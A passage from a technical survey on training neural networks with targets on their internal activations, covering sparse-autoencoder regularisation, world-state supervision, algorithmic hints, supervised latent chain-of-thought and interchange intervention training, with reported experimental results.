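After training, they fitted new SAEs to the finished model and to an ordinary one, and repeated the comparison with ten pairs of models. At most layers, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed the regularised model's predictions less than the ordinary model's when both used the same number of features. At layer 3, the improvement was unreliable. Without reconstructions, the regularised model's predictions were slightly better than the ordinary model's, possibly because the added losses reduced overfitting to the small dataset.

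Fitting new SAEs shows that the model itself changed, but it does not independently test understanding, because the new SAEs measure much the same thing that training rewarded. The researchers acknowledge that a model could improve its scores by combining several concepts in one feature. They saw no sign of this in the features they worked with, but they report no systematic test for it.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still teach people nothing about the model, if it had unlimited features and used a separate one for each activation. In their tests of over 200 SAEs, those with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity were not reliably the best at separating concepts. Sparsity can also distort a feature's meaning through a problem called feature absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate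 on a few of them because a narrower feature already covers those words.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores by training SAEs whose feature directions or activation patterns stayed random or close to random. These came close to fully trained SAEs on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them on an editing test (0.73 against 0.72). Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of SAEBench's measures could get worse as an SAE trained. On many others, which of several similar SAEs scored best depended on the random seed. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, so the improvement on Shakespeare, averaged over ten pairs, is probably real. But it is an improvement in reconstruction, and the near-random SAEs show that a good score can be weak evidence that the features mean anything to a person.

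## Training models to encode the state of the world they describe

Most of the concepts in the previous sections describe what a passage is about, so they barely change from one sentence to the next. A story also has a state, the set of facts that are true at a given point, which can change with every sentence. State supervision trains a model's activations to encode those facts.

The short story below shows what the labels look like.

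| Text | State label after the sentence |
|---|---|
| Mara puts the cellar key in the box. | The cellar key is in the box. The box is open. |
| She locks the box and gives its key to Tom. | The cellar key is in the box. The box is locked. Tom has the key to the box. |
| Tom drives into town. | The cellar key is in the box. The box is locked. Tom is in town with the key to the box. Mara cannot open the box. |

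Because the story has just mentioned Mara, a key and a cellar, a model that relies on which words tend to occur together may continue with "Mara takes the key and opens the cellar", which is fluent but impossible. To avoid this error, the model has to combine facts from all three sentences, and the last label gives it the conclusion directly.

### A second decoder that writes the state

The founding case is Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*. It is now a piece of history, since its main experiments used BART-base, a model with 139 million parameters. BART has two parts. An encoder turns the text so far, T, into activations, and a decoder writes the next sentence, T′, from them. Li and colleagues added a second decoder, which reads the same activations and writes the state label S in ordinary sentences. Training maximises

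Σ log p(T′ | T) + Σ log p(S | T)

The first sum covers all training examples and the second only those with state labels. This is the combined objective from the first section with λ = 1. Both decoders share the encoder, so correcting errors in the predicted state also changes the activations that the original decoder receives. The finished model doesn't use the second decoder, so it runs exactly as it did before.

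Li and colleagues argue that the encoder has to encode the state to satisfy this objective. But a decoder that can write whole sentences may, like any powerful probe, work out the state itself, leaving the encoder little need to change. The researchers tested the model's behaviour and did not probe the encoder, so their results cannot show how much the encoder learned to work out the state.

### Inferring the missing labels

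Writing state labels by hand is slow, so the researchers also developed a way to infer them. They trained another model to predict the next sentence from the state. For each unlabelled example, they sampled several candidate states and kept the one with the highest value of

p(S | T) · p(T′ | S)

They then trained on the chosen labels and repeated the process. By this measure, a good label is likely given the earlier text and helps predict what comes next.

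Suppose the text is "Mara puts the key in the box and shuts the lid", and the next sentence is "She needs Tom's help to get it out again". With invented probabilities, the choice looks like this:

| Candidate state | Probability given the text | Probability it gives the next sentence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box is closed. | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| The box is locked. | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

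The method chooses "locked", although "closed" is more likely from the earlier text alone. The next sentence is available during training but not in use, so the state is easier to guess during training. But the method selects labels that help with prediction, which doesn't guarantee that they are true.

### How much coherence improved

The researchers used two datasets. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player searches a house for an object, unlocking doors and containers on the way. The model proposed next actions, and the game's simulator checked whether they were possible. TRIP contains pairs of five-sentence stories, one plausible and one not, and the model had to judge whether each sentence made sense. The table gives averages and standard errors over eight runs, with 1,000 training examples unless stated otherwise.

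| Training | TextWorld: possible actions | TRIP: stories judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.4% ± 2.4 | 36.5% ± 3.5 |
| 500 state labels | 80.5% ± 1.8 | 43.6% ± 1.0 |
| 500 state labels, the rest inferred | 83.4% ± 1.4 | 43.6% ± 1.0 |
| 1,000 state labels | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 43.0% ± 1.7 |
| Text only, 10,000 examples | 83.6% ± 2.5 | not tested |

On TextWorld, the auxiliary loss alone added only one or two points, which is within the margin of error. Adding inferred labels brought the gain to four points, about as much as training on 9,000 more texts. The four-point gain is still only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, if the runs were independent. The seven-point gain on TRIP has stronger support, at about twice the standard error, though the model still misjudged more than half of the stories. Inferring labels did not help on TRIP.

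### Which facts are worth supervising

TextWorld's simulator records every fact about the game, so Li and colleagues could compare different choices of label. With supervision on the full state, 78.0% of the model's actions were possible, no better than the 79.4% from training on text alone. With supervision on only the facts that were both known and relevant, 81.5% were possible. A fact is known if it follows from the text so far, and relevant if changing it would change what could plausibly happen next. In practice, the relevant facts were the player's location, the items within reach and the available exits.

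In the story about Mara, a full state label might list the contents of an attic that the text never mentions. No encoder can infer these from the story, so the auxiliary loss would train the model to guess or memorise them. The full-state models are also a useful control because they had the same extra decoder and an extra loss but did not improve, so extra training of this kind is not enough by itself. The differences are again small compared with the standard errors.

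A similar comparison on TRIP used GPT-3 with 12 labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. The dataset's original labels track up to 15 attributes of each object, such as whether a shirt is clean. Adding them raised accuracy from 59.3% to 62.8%, while the researchers' own labels raised it to 68.1%. Their labels also included consequences, such as "Tom does not have his gloves" after "Tom packed his gloves in his suitcase" and "Tom checked his suitcase in at the airport".

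Choosing such facts is much harder outside a game, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to the next sentence of an open-ended story. The researchers therefore looked at each example's actual next sentence and tried to include at least the facts that would help predict it.

### Putting the state into the training text

A simpler approach is to write the state into the text the model learns to predict. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, Toshniwal (2022) first tried this with chess. The model had GPT-2's architecture and learned from games in a notation that gives only the squares a piece moves from and to, such as "e2e4". To predict a legal move, it had to keep track of which piece stood on each square. Toshniwal added the name of the moving piece to a random 15% to 25% of moves during training, but to none during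 testing.

With 15,000 training games, this raised the share of legal moves from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 50,000 games, the share rose from 92.9% to 94.9%, and with 200,000 it fell slightly, from 97.7% to 97.0%. State labels helped most when data were scarce, and they mainly reduced errors related to the information they contained. In the smallest dataset, moves impossible for the piece on that square fell from 168 to 20 in 1,000 positions. Moves through other pieces rose from 48 to 58, and moves that left the player's own king in check hardly changed.

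The second experiment used BART and texts about pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. An earlier study had trained a linear probe on the activations of a model trained without state labels, and the probe identified a beaker's contents 75% of the time. Toshniwal tested whether such a model used this information by having it choose the most likely next instruction from a list of possible and impossible ones. It chose a possible one in 48 of 100 cases, against about 46 expected by chance, so it apparently made little use of the information.

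Toshniwal then trained two versions with state labels. One learned to write either the state or the next instruction, as separate tasks. The other sometimes wrote the state and then the instruction in a single sequence.

| Training | Beaker states correct | Possible instruction chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Next instruction only | 75.0% (probe) | 48% |
| State and instruction as separate tasks | 92.2% | 70% |
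| State sometimes written before the instruction | 90.1% | 74% |

The first column compares a probe's output with what the other two models wrote, so the differences in it are a poor measure of how much the activations improved. The second column is better evidence because it measures the instructions the models chose. The version that was slightly worse at reporting the state was slightly better at choosing an instruction, though a difference of four cases in 100 could easily be due to chance.

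Simulators supplied perfect labels for both experiments, but imperfect automatic labels can also help somewhat. In a third experiment, another model marked which earlier person or thing a word referred to, and Toshniwal inserted these references into the text used to fine-tune GPT-2. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, rose from 59.1% to 61.3%.

Training on state text changes the activations only indirectly, through the ordinary loss on the model's output. It can still change how the model works when no state appears in the text. Neither beaker model wrote out the state before choosing an instruction, yet both chose much better than the model trained without labels. With an auxiliary decoder or a linear head, the target instead applies to chosen activations, and the model never has to write the state.

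Models can also write out the state during use. Li and colleagues had GPT-3 do this before judging TRIP sentences. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 70.7% when the prompt included state labels for all 80 example sentences, although they ran the experiment only once. People can easily read and correct a written state, and later words can depend on it directly. But it makes the output longer, and a mistake in it may lead to further mistakes. State information in the activations adds no text, but a person needs a probe to read it and an intervention to check whether the model uses it.

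### Supervising state in models that plan without language

Most recent tests of state supervision involve latent world models, which are not language models. They take in images and actions and produce no text. An encoder turns an image into a vector z, called a latent state, and a predictor estimates how z will change after an action. To plan, a search procedure tries many sequences of actions and chooses the one that minimises

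‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the predicted final latent state and z_g is the latent state of an image showing the goal. If z leaves out the position of an object, the planner cannot tell whether that object will end up in the right place.

Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of this in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*. They trained LeWorldModel on a simple simulation in which a planner moves one ball to a target while another bounces around. Distances between latent states correlated with the position of the bouncing ball but not with that of the controlled ball (correlation −0.01). With a four-step plan, the planner succeeded in only 1.1% of trials.

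The researchers added a small head that learned to predict the balls' positions and sizes from the latent state, and discarded it after training. Success rose to 92.4%. With six bouncing balls, it rose from 1.9% to 67.2%. The model represented the controlled ball better, with the correlation rising to 0.43, but represented the single bouncing ball slightly worse, with the correlation falling from 0.42 to 0.33.

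The head had only two layers because slightly deeper heads began to reintroduce the original problem, presumably by doing more of the computation themselves.

Gains were much smaller where the ordinary model already planned well. In four standard tasks, success rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues ran 250 trials of each task, so these gains are 5 to 12 extra successes per task.

### Supervising only what decides success

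Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, went further in choosing which facts to supervise. A robot task usually has an explicit test of success. In their "stack" task, for example, the robot's hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position and the cube within 4 cm. The best linear estimate of the hand's position from LeWorldModel's latent state was typically off by 3.2 cm, which is too imprecise to tell success from failure.

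They supervised only the quantities that appear in the success test. Leaving out constants that adjust for the number of frames and dimensions, the loss is

L = L_wm + Σ_k λ_k·(‖W_k·z − p_k‖² + ‖W_k·ẑ − p_k‖²)

L_wm is the model's ordinary loss, p_k is the true value of quantity k, and W_k is a linear head. The same head reads both the encoder's latent state z and the predicted state ẑ, because the planner compares the two. The researchers discarded the heads after training, so planning needed no extra computation or sensors.

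The table shows how supervising the position of the hand, the object or both changed success rates. In PushT, a disk that pushes a T-shaped block counts as the hand. Only the changes of 2 points or more are statistically significant.

| Task | Success without supervision | Hand | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | 30.1% | −1.3 | −0.4 | +5.1 |
| Put a pod in a coffee machine | 34.0% | 0.0 | +3.9 | −0.6 |
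| Move a cube | 68.5% | +0.3 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| PushT | 91.5% | +2.0 | +0.2 | +3.5 |

In PushT, supervising the object alone made almost no difference, probably because the success test there depends mostly on the disk.

Supervising one quantity could also make the model worse at handling another. The researchers split the stacking trials into those where the cube was already in place, so only the hand had to move, and those where the robot also had to carry the cube.

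| Supervised quantity | Only the hand must move | The cube must move too |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cubes | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +9.1 | +1.2 |

The opposite effects nearly cancel out in the overall success rate, so supervising only the hand or only the cubes seemed to do nothing.

The researchers trained models with and without the auxiliary loss on the same demonstrations for the same number of passes, and tested them on the same 2,000 trials. Supervising quantities that the success test did not use made no significant difference. They tried this with the hand's position when moving a cube, and with the fingertip's position in a fifth task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Supervising the arm's joint angles did not help either, even though success in that task depends on them. Some identical poses were recorded with angles a full turn apart, so an image was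 not enough to determine the correct value.

A further control compared giving a model a fact with training it to keep that fact. In another world model, the predictor received the hand's position as an input, but the latent state did not retain it precisely enough. Using the position as a training target raised success at stacking by 7.1 points.

The main weakness is that Hara and Suzuki trained only one model for most conditions. Their significance tests account for chance differences between trials, but not between training runs. Five stacking models trained with supervision on both quantities, using different weights and random seeds, improved by 1.4 to 11.4 points. Following their advice to supervise every quantity in the success test also brought no gain on the coffee task. There is fairly good evidence that this kind of supervision can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

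### Better readout without better planning

In one case, the supervised quantity became easier to read while planning got worse. Hara and Suzuki repeated the stacking experiment with V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder whose parameters they kept fixed. When they supervised the hand, the error in reading its position from the predicted latent state fell from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, but the success rate also fell, from 29.5% to 24.4%.

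A linear head can recover a quantity that has almost no effect on the planner. Suppose one number in the latent state equals 0.01 times the hand's position in centimetres. The head can recover the position exactly by multiplying that number by 100. But moving the hand by 2 cm changes the number by only 0.02, which adds 0.0004 to the squared distance that the planner minimises, so differences in other numbers can easily outweigh it.

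This doesn't fully explain the V-JEPA 2 result. Measuring distance along the directions the head used to read the hand's position should have made the position count for more, but it did not restore success to its original level. The cause remains unknown.

### Weak results and competing objectives

Training a model to predict a fact is unlikely to help much if its input already contains that fact. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction*, trained a language model with a video encoder to plan the next steps of tasks such as assembling a sofa. One auxiliary task was to name the person's goal, which is a fact about the situation that the right plan depends on, though not a physical state. Leaving this task out lowered the share of fully correct plans from 29.1% to 28.9% for three steps, and from 20.5% to 19.6% for four.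 The effect may be small because the prompt for the main task already states the goal.

Giving a model extra memory to hold a state is not enough either. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, trained small transformers to read a text map of a maze and a list of moves, then predict the final position. One version had additional memory cells, and another had memory arranged as a two-dimensional grid, like the maze. Neither had labels for the intermediate states its memory should hold.

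| Maze | Moves | Ordinary model | Extra memory cells | Grid memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 with keys | 4 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| 4×4 with keys | 2 | 0.951 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| 3×4 with rivers | 2 | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.973 |

The figures are the share of correct answers on new mazes. On the 3×3 mazes, the model with extra cells answered every training example correctly but generalised less well than the ordinary model. The grid memory shows that a suitable structure can sometimes make state labels unnecessary. Potapov did not test whether labels would have made the extra cells useful. The models also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory's structure.

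Training for state information can also conflict with a model's other objectives. In *ALPS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image encoder for estimating the positions of objects, matching images with text and reconstructing images. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing the reconstruction objective lowered the error in estimated positions by 8.5%, and removing the captioning objective lowered it by 4.3%. But removing every objective except image-text matching raised the error slightly. The conflict therefore depends on which objectives developers combine, not only on how many.

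The researchers then used a second stage of training, without state labels, to improve the encoder's information about object positions. The encoder learned to predict its own earlier activations for the same part of an image after changes in cropping, scale and colour. This cut the position error by 17% and changed the accuracy of matching images with captions by at most half a point. When they applied the same training to SigLIP 2, an existing image-text model, its position error fell by 23%, but its accuracy at finding the right caption for an image fell by 7.5 points on one dataset and 11.4 on another. A lower learning rate reduced these drops to 2.3 and 2.9 points, but also made the improvement in position error smaller.

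Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from how each model produces the vector it compares with text. Their encoder averages the activations from all parts of the image, so local changes can cancel out. SigLIP 2 combines them in a more complex way, which may be easier to disrupt when the activations change.

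## Supervising the intermediate steps of a computation

A training target can specify what a model's activations should encode at each step of a calculation. Suppose a model has to add 7, 6, 9 and 4 modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of the sum.

| Step | Number added | Running total (the target for the activation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

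Ordinary training supplies only the answer, 6. There are 10,000 possible lists of four digits and 10 billion lists of ten digits, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. If the running total is a training target at each step, the model has only 100 cases to learn (ten totals times ten digits). Once it has learned them, it can add a list of any length by repeating the step.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used a target of this kind to teach a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. Digit k of the answer, counting from 0 at the right, depends on

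ĉ_k = (sum of a_i·b_j over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

where a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers. The last digit of ĉ_k goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, ĉ_0 is 2×4 = 8, ĉ_1 is 2×3 + 1×4 = 10, and ĉ_2 is 1×3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

After ordinary fine-tuning, a two-layer model got less than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. Both learned the digits near the ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. Adding a loss that trained a linear head to read ĉ_k from the activations raised the two-layer model's accuracy to 99%. This is strong evidence of greater reliability, because accuracy was measured on the model's answers. The researchers had to know which quantity to supervise. They had checked their choice on a model that learned multiplication from written steps, and found that its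 activations encoded ĉ_k far more accurately than the failing model's did.

### Hints for textbook algorithms

In neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that trains networks to carry out textbook algorithms, researchers call the training targets for intermediate steps "hints". Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) collected 30 algorithms, with hints for each, in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. They considered hints fundamental to progress, partly because inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify which algorithm was used. Insertion sort and heapsort, for example, return the same sorted list.

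Insertion sort takes one number at a time and moves it to its place among those already sorted:

5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

The hints record the order of the numbers after each step, the position the algorithm has reached, and the slot where it put the latest number. The benchmark's graph neural networks keep one vector per number and update every vector at each step using messages from the others. Small decoders predict the next hints from these vectors, and the predictions become part of the input to the next step. During training, the true hints replace the predictions half of the time, much as Steerling-8B's training mixed true concept labels with predicted ones.

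The networks trained on problems with 16 items. On new problems of that size, the best type of network scored over 90% on nearly all of eight representative algorithms. But on problems with 64 items, no type averaged more than 51% across the 30 algorithms. So even with hints, most networks had not learned a procedure that worked regardless of problem size. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reported that hints mostly lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data.

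### Competing without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) argued in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* that hints can force a network to work one step at a time when it could work in parallel. In the benchmark, the answer to a sorting problem is a pointer from each number to the next smaller one. A network can find all the pointers at once by comparing every number with every other, whereas insertion sort places one number per step. Their network trained without hints had almost all of its final pointers after the first few steps.

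They also found that a network trained with insertion-sort hints was poor at connecting the order it predicted as a hint with the order it gave as its answer. It may have learned the two as separate tasks, in which case the labelled information was present but did not determine the output, as with the finance probe in the first section. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) later found that the benchmark's insertion-sort network fits its hints only weakly, and that the sorted list can often be read from its activations before insertion sort would have finished.

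Earlier networks without hints also lacked the loop that feeds decoded information back into the next step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept the loop but set no targets for what passed through it. For some problems, they added a loss based on pairs of inputs that need the same steps. For example, any method that sorts by comparing numbers takes the same steps on 5, 2, 4 and 9, 1, 6, because both lists have the same relative order. The loss therefore trains the network to produce similar activations for the two lists at every step. This still supervises activations, but it specifies a property of the computation without specifying the steps themselves.

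The table shows scores on problems with 64 items. Hint-ReLIC uses hints in a more advanced way and trains the network to ignore anything irrelevant to the current step.

| Problem | Plain hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints | No hints, with similarity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 92.7% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Kruskal's minimum spanning tree | 91.2% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
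| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 76.8% | 66.4% | not tested |
| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | 46.5% | 72.2% | 42.2% | not tested |

The improved network without hints beat plain hints on 14 of 18 problems. That count slightly overstates its advantage, because a network with no prescribed algorithm has only one result for sorting, which the comparison uses four times. The networks without hints did worse than Hint-ReLIC on 10 of the 17 problems with results for both. Hints are therefore not necessary for good performance, but they can still help a lot when researchers use them well.

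### Fitting every hint and still failing

A network can also fit its training hints perfectly and still fail later. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained networks on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, one link further at each step. The hint at each step was the set of nodes reached so far. Six of 23 networks reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on large graphs that were both deep and dense. After several correct steps, these networks marked nodes as reached before the search had reached them.

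Almost all the training graphs were at most five links deep, so the hints constrained the activations for only a few steps. The network also received each node's link count, which the search doesn't need. Unusually high link counts gradually pushed the activations towards "reached". Resetting the activations every four steps, while keeping the set of reached nodes, fixed five of the six networks. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data prevented the failure altogether.

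### Keeping only the labelled state between steps

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a transformer that keeps only the labelled information after each step. Its task is a larger version of the modular sum. A list of equations defines up to 128 variables modulo 23, and the model must find the value of each.

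| Iteration | Values that become targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | a = 20, b = 2, c = 6, d = 14 |
| 2 | e = a + b = 22, f = b + c = 8, g = c × d = 15 |
| 3 | h = e × f = 15, i = f − c + g = 17 |

The transformer is recurrent, which means it applies the same block of layers again and again. The number of iterations grows with the depth of the equations. After each iteration t, a linear layer W reads a value from the activation E_i of each variable i, and training minimises

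L = Σ_t Σ_i ℓ(W·E_i^(t), true value of i), counting only variables with depth at most t

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. The loss therefore covers a to d in the first iteration, a to g in the second, and all nine variables in the third.

The model then picks the most probable value for each variable and replaces the activation with a learned vector for that value. It does the same for the variable's name, the operation and the type of symbol. The next iteration receives the same vector whether the value 15 has a probability of 0.90 or 0.99. This prevents small errors from building up across iterations and the activation from carrying hidden information forward. Hard concepts block part of the leakage in bottleneck models in the same way, with some loss of accuracy. Here, this replacement discards nothing important, because the next iteration needs only names, operations and values.

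Finally, Altabaa and colleagues randomly changed some of the stored values during training, so that the model had to learn to find and repair mistakes. The models trained on graphs of up to 32 variables, and a graph counted as solved only if every value was right.

| Training | Result on graphs of up to 128 variables |
|---|---|
| Final values only | Fails on all but small graphs, even within the training range |
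| Written steps | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, good up to about 40, then drops quickly |
| Supervised internal steps | Better than written steps, with a slow decline as graphs grow |
| The same, with discrete states | Much better, with 99.98% solved in the best run |
| The same, with error correction | Nearly perfect at every size tested |

Error correction brought a significant gain when the repeated block had four layers, but not when it had two. The researchers suggest that the model needs the extra layers to correct earlier mistakes before it computes new values.

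The comparison shows that discrete states help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of supervising the steps, because the recurrent model trained only on final values also used a fixed number of iterations. For each method, the researchers reported the version that did best on the test sizes, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

The targets specified what the model should represent after each iteration but not how it should compute it. The researchers changed inputs and traced the effects, and found that the first layer of the best two-layer model copies the names of the variables in an equation and the second looks up their values. The model then adds the values using periodic functions such as cos(2πk(x + y + z)/23), which repeat every 23 and so handle the modulus automatically.

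### Hidden reasoning that decodes into written steps

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Some methods save tokens by replacing the written steps with vectors. The model takes its last activation, z_1, as the next input instead of a word, computes z_2 from it, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps before it writes the answer.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that training a language model to reason in vectors instead of words can be unstable when only the final answer is supervised. They trained GPT-2 on school mathematics problems using Coconut, a method of this kind. Accuracy generally rose as the number of reasoning vectors increased from one to four, then fell to 12.5% with five. The vectors in the failed model had become nearly identical and represented numbers but hardly any operators such as plus and minus. *What Makes Effective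 Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise reports that the vectors drift away from the model's representations of words when only the answer is supervised, and that supervising the reasoning process makes training much more stable.

SIM-CoT adds a decoder that receives a single vector z_k and has to write out step k, for example "12 × 3 = 36". The objective is

L = λ_step·Σ_k −log p(step k | z_k) − λ_ans·log p(answer | question, all z_k)

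Developers remove this decoder after training, as they do with the state decoder in the previous section. Training with SIM-CoT remained stable for up to eight reasoning vectors, the most that Wei and colleagues tried.

They added the decoder to Coconut and to CODI, a stronger method that trains hidden reasoning to match the activations produced by written reasoning. The table gives accuracy on new problems of the kind used in training.

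| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 1B | 58.4% | 33.2% | 42.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3B | 71.5% | not tested | not tested | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 8B | 71.7% | not tested | not tested | 61.1% | 64.1% |

Step supervision helps Coconut a lot and CODI a little, probably because CODI already uses information from the written steps. On these problems, the 8B model with SIM-CoT is still 7.6 points behind written reasoning, despite Wei and colleagues' claim that SIM-CoT closes the gap on larger models. On three other sets of problems, SIM-CoT averaged 65.2%, ahead of written reasoning at 62.6%, but CODI alone had already reached 64.4%.

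The decoder also lets people read each vector as an equation. But like the state decoder, it may do some of the computation itself, so z_k may contain only "12 × 3" and the decoder may calculate 36. Replacing the 1B model's decoder with a 3B or 8B one slightly reduced accuracy, which would make sense if a stronger decoder needs less information from the vector.

A vector can be readable without affecting the answer. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that steering Coconut's vectors had very little effect and that the model relied on shortcuts in the test data. They studied Coconut without step supervision, so their result may not apply to SIM-CoT. To find out, researchers could change SIM-CoT's vectors one step at a time and see which changes affect the answer, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did for Coconut and CODI in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*.

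### Two mechanisms for the same task

Researchers who set step targets assume that the prescribed steps suit the model. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied what language models learn when nobody prescribes the internal steps. Their models read a series of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and gave the order of the objects after each one.

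Some models learned an associative mechanism, which combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the length covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. The researchers found no sign of the more obvious method, which is to update the order one rearrangement at a time. If each update needed its own layer, a 12-layer transformer could follow only 12 rearrangements this way.

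Other models first worked out the parity of the result, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to produce. Parity is itself a running total, modulo 2. With three objects, knowing the parity rules out three of the six possible orders. These models then found the rest of the answer with a pairing method similar to the first. Linear probes could read parity from their early layers. The researchers confirmed that the two groups of models worked differently by copying activations from one input's run into another's. The next section describes a training method based on this test.

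Models with the purely associative mechanism generally handled longer sequences and learned faster. Those that started with parity still got it right on sequences too long for them to get the full order right. A model's architecture and starting parameters mostly determined which mechanism it learned, but the order of the training data sometimes changed it.

Li, Guo and Andreas could also steer which mechanism a model learned. Models they first trained to predict parity alone went on to learn the parity-based mechanism, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. New models first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents with topic-like patterns all learned the associative mechanism. First training on documents made of random items made no difference.

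Training models on parity led them to a worse solution, even though parity is a correct, relevant and easily labeled intermediate result. So a correct intermediate label can be a poor training target. The experiment doesn't show that an auxiliary loss on activations would have the same effect, because it applied the parity targets to outputs, in an earlier stage of training.

### When to prescribe the steps

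Prescribing steps is most useful when ordinary training can't find a solution, as with multiplication. The model must also be able to compute each target from the previous one in a single step. Altabaa and colleagues' recurrent model can do this for as many steps as a problem needs. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so training it on targets that advance one step per layer would limit it to short problems and discourage it from learning the pairing method that handles long ones.

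*FloydNet* (2026) describes a newer network for reasoning about relations and reports results that fit this pattern. Hints improved six of the benchmark's tasks but not most of the others. Three of the six were dynamic programming problems, such as finding the longest common subsequence of two strings, where each result builds on the results of smaller problems. The comparison is uneven because hints take up memory and the networks with hints had only 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 for those without.

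Prescribed steps are more likely to harm a model's performance when a task has a parallel solution, as sorting does, or when the labels come from a procedure designed for a different kind of machine. A good score on problems of the training size won't reveal the harm, so developers need to compare models trained with and without step targets on problems that are larger and differently structured. Larger problems alone are not enough, because the six breadth-first search networks that failed on deep, dense graphs still solved much deeper mazes with few links per node.

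## Interchange intervention training: supervising what a representation does

A step target specifies what an activation should encode but not what later layers should do with it, so the encoded information may go unused, like the finance label in the first section. Interventions can reveal this, so Arora prefers them to probes in *The Hittite problem*.

Geiger and colleagues turned interchange interventions into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT). During training, they copy an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another, and penalise the model if its answer doesn't change as it should.

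### Swapping a partial sum

The method needs a causal model, which is a small program or diagram that lists the variables in a task and the rule for computing each one. A causal model for adding three numbers could be

S = a + b

answer = S + c

Researchers then choose an alignment, which assigns each variable to particular activations. Here, S is assigned to an activation h.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a source and a base. The researchers run the network on the source and save the value of h. They then run it on the base, replacing the value of h with the saved one. The same swap in the causal model gives the target answer.

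Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. The source's partial sum is 9, and the base still supplies c = 3, so the answer after the swap must be 12. Neither input has this answer by itself (they add up to 6 and 15). The loss is

L_swap = Σ ℓ(N(b, h ← h(s)), C(b, S ← S(s)))

where N is the network's output, C is the causal model's answer, ℓ is an ordinary output loss, and the sum covers pairs of a base b and a source s. Developers add this to the task loss. The gradient flows back through both runs, so one update can teach early layers to compute the partial sum and later layers to use it.

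This loss penalizes a copy of the partial sum that the output ignores. Suppose a network computes h = a + b and a second activation g = k·(a + b) + c, and outputs w·h + g. Its output equals a + b + c whenever w + k = 1.

| w | k | Output for 1, 2, 3 | Output after the swap | Squared error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

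All three networks add correctly, and a probe can read the partial sum from h in each, so neither the task loss nor a side head on h can distinguish between them. Only the last network passes the swap test, because its output gets the partial sum entirely from h.

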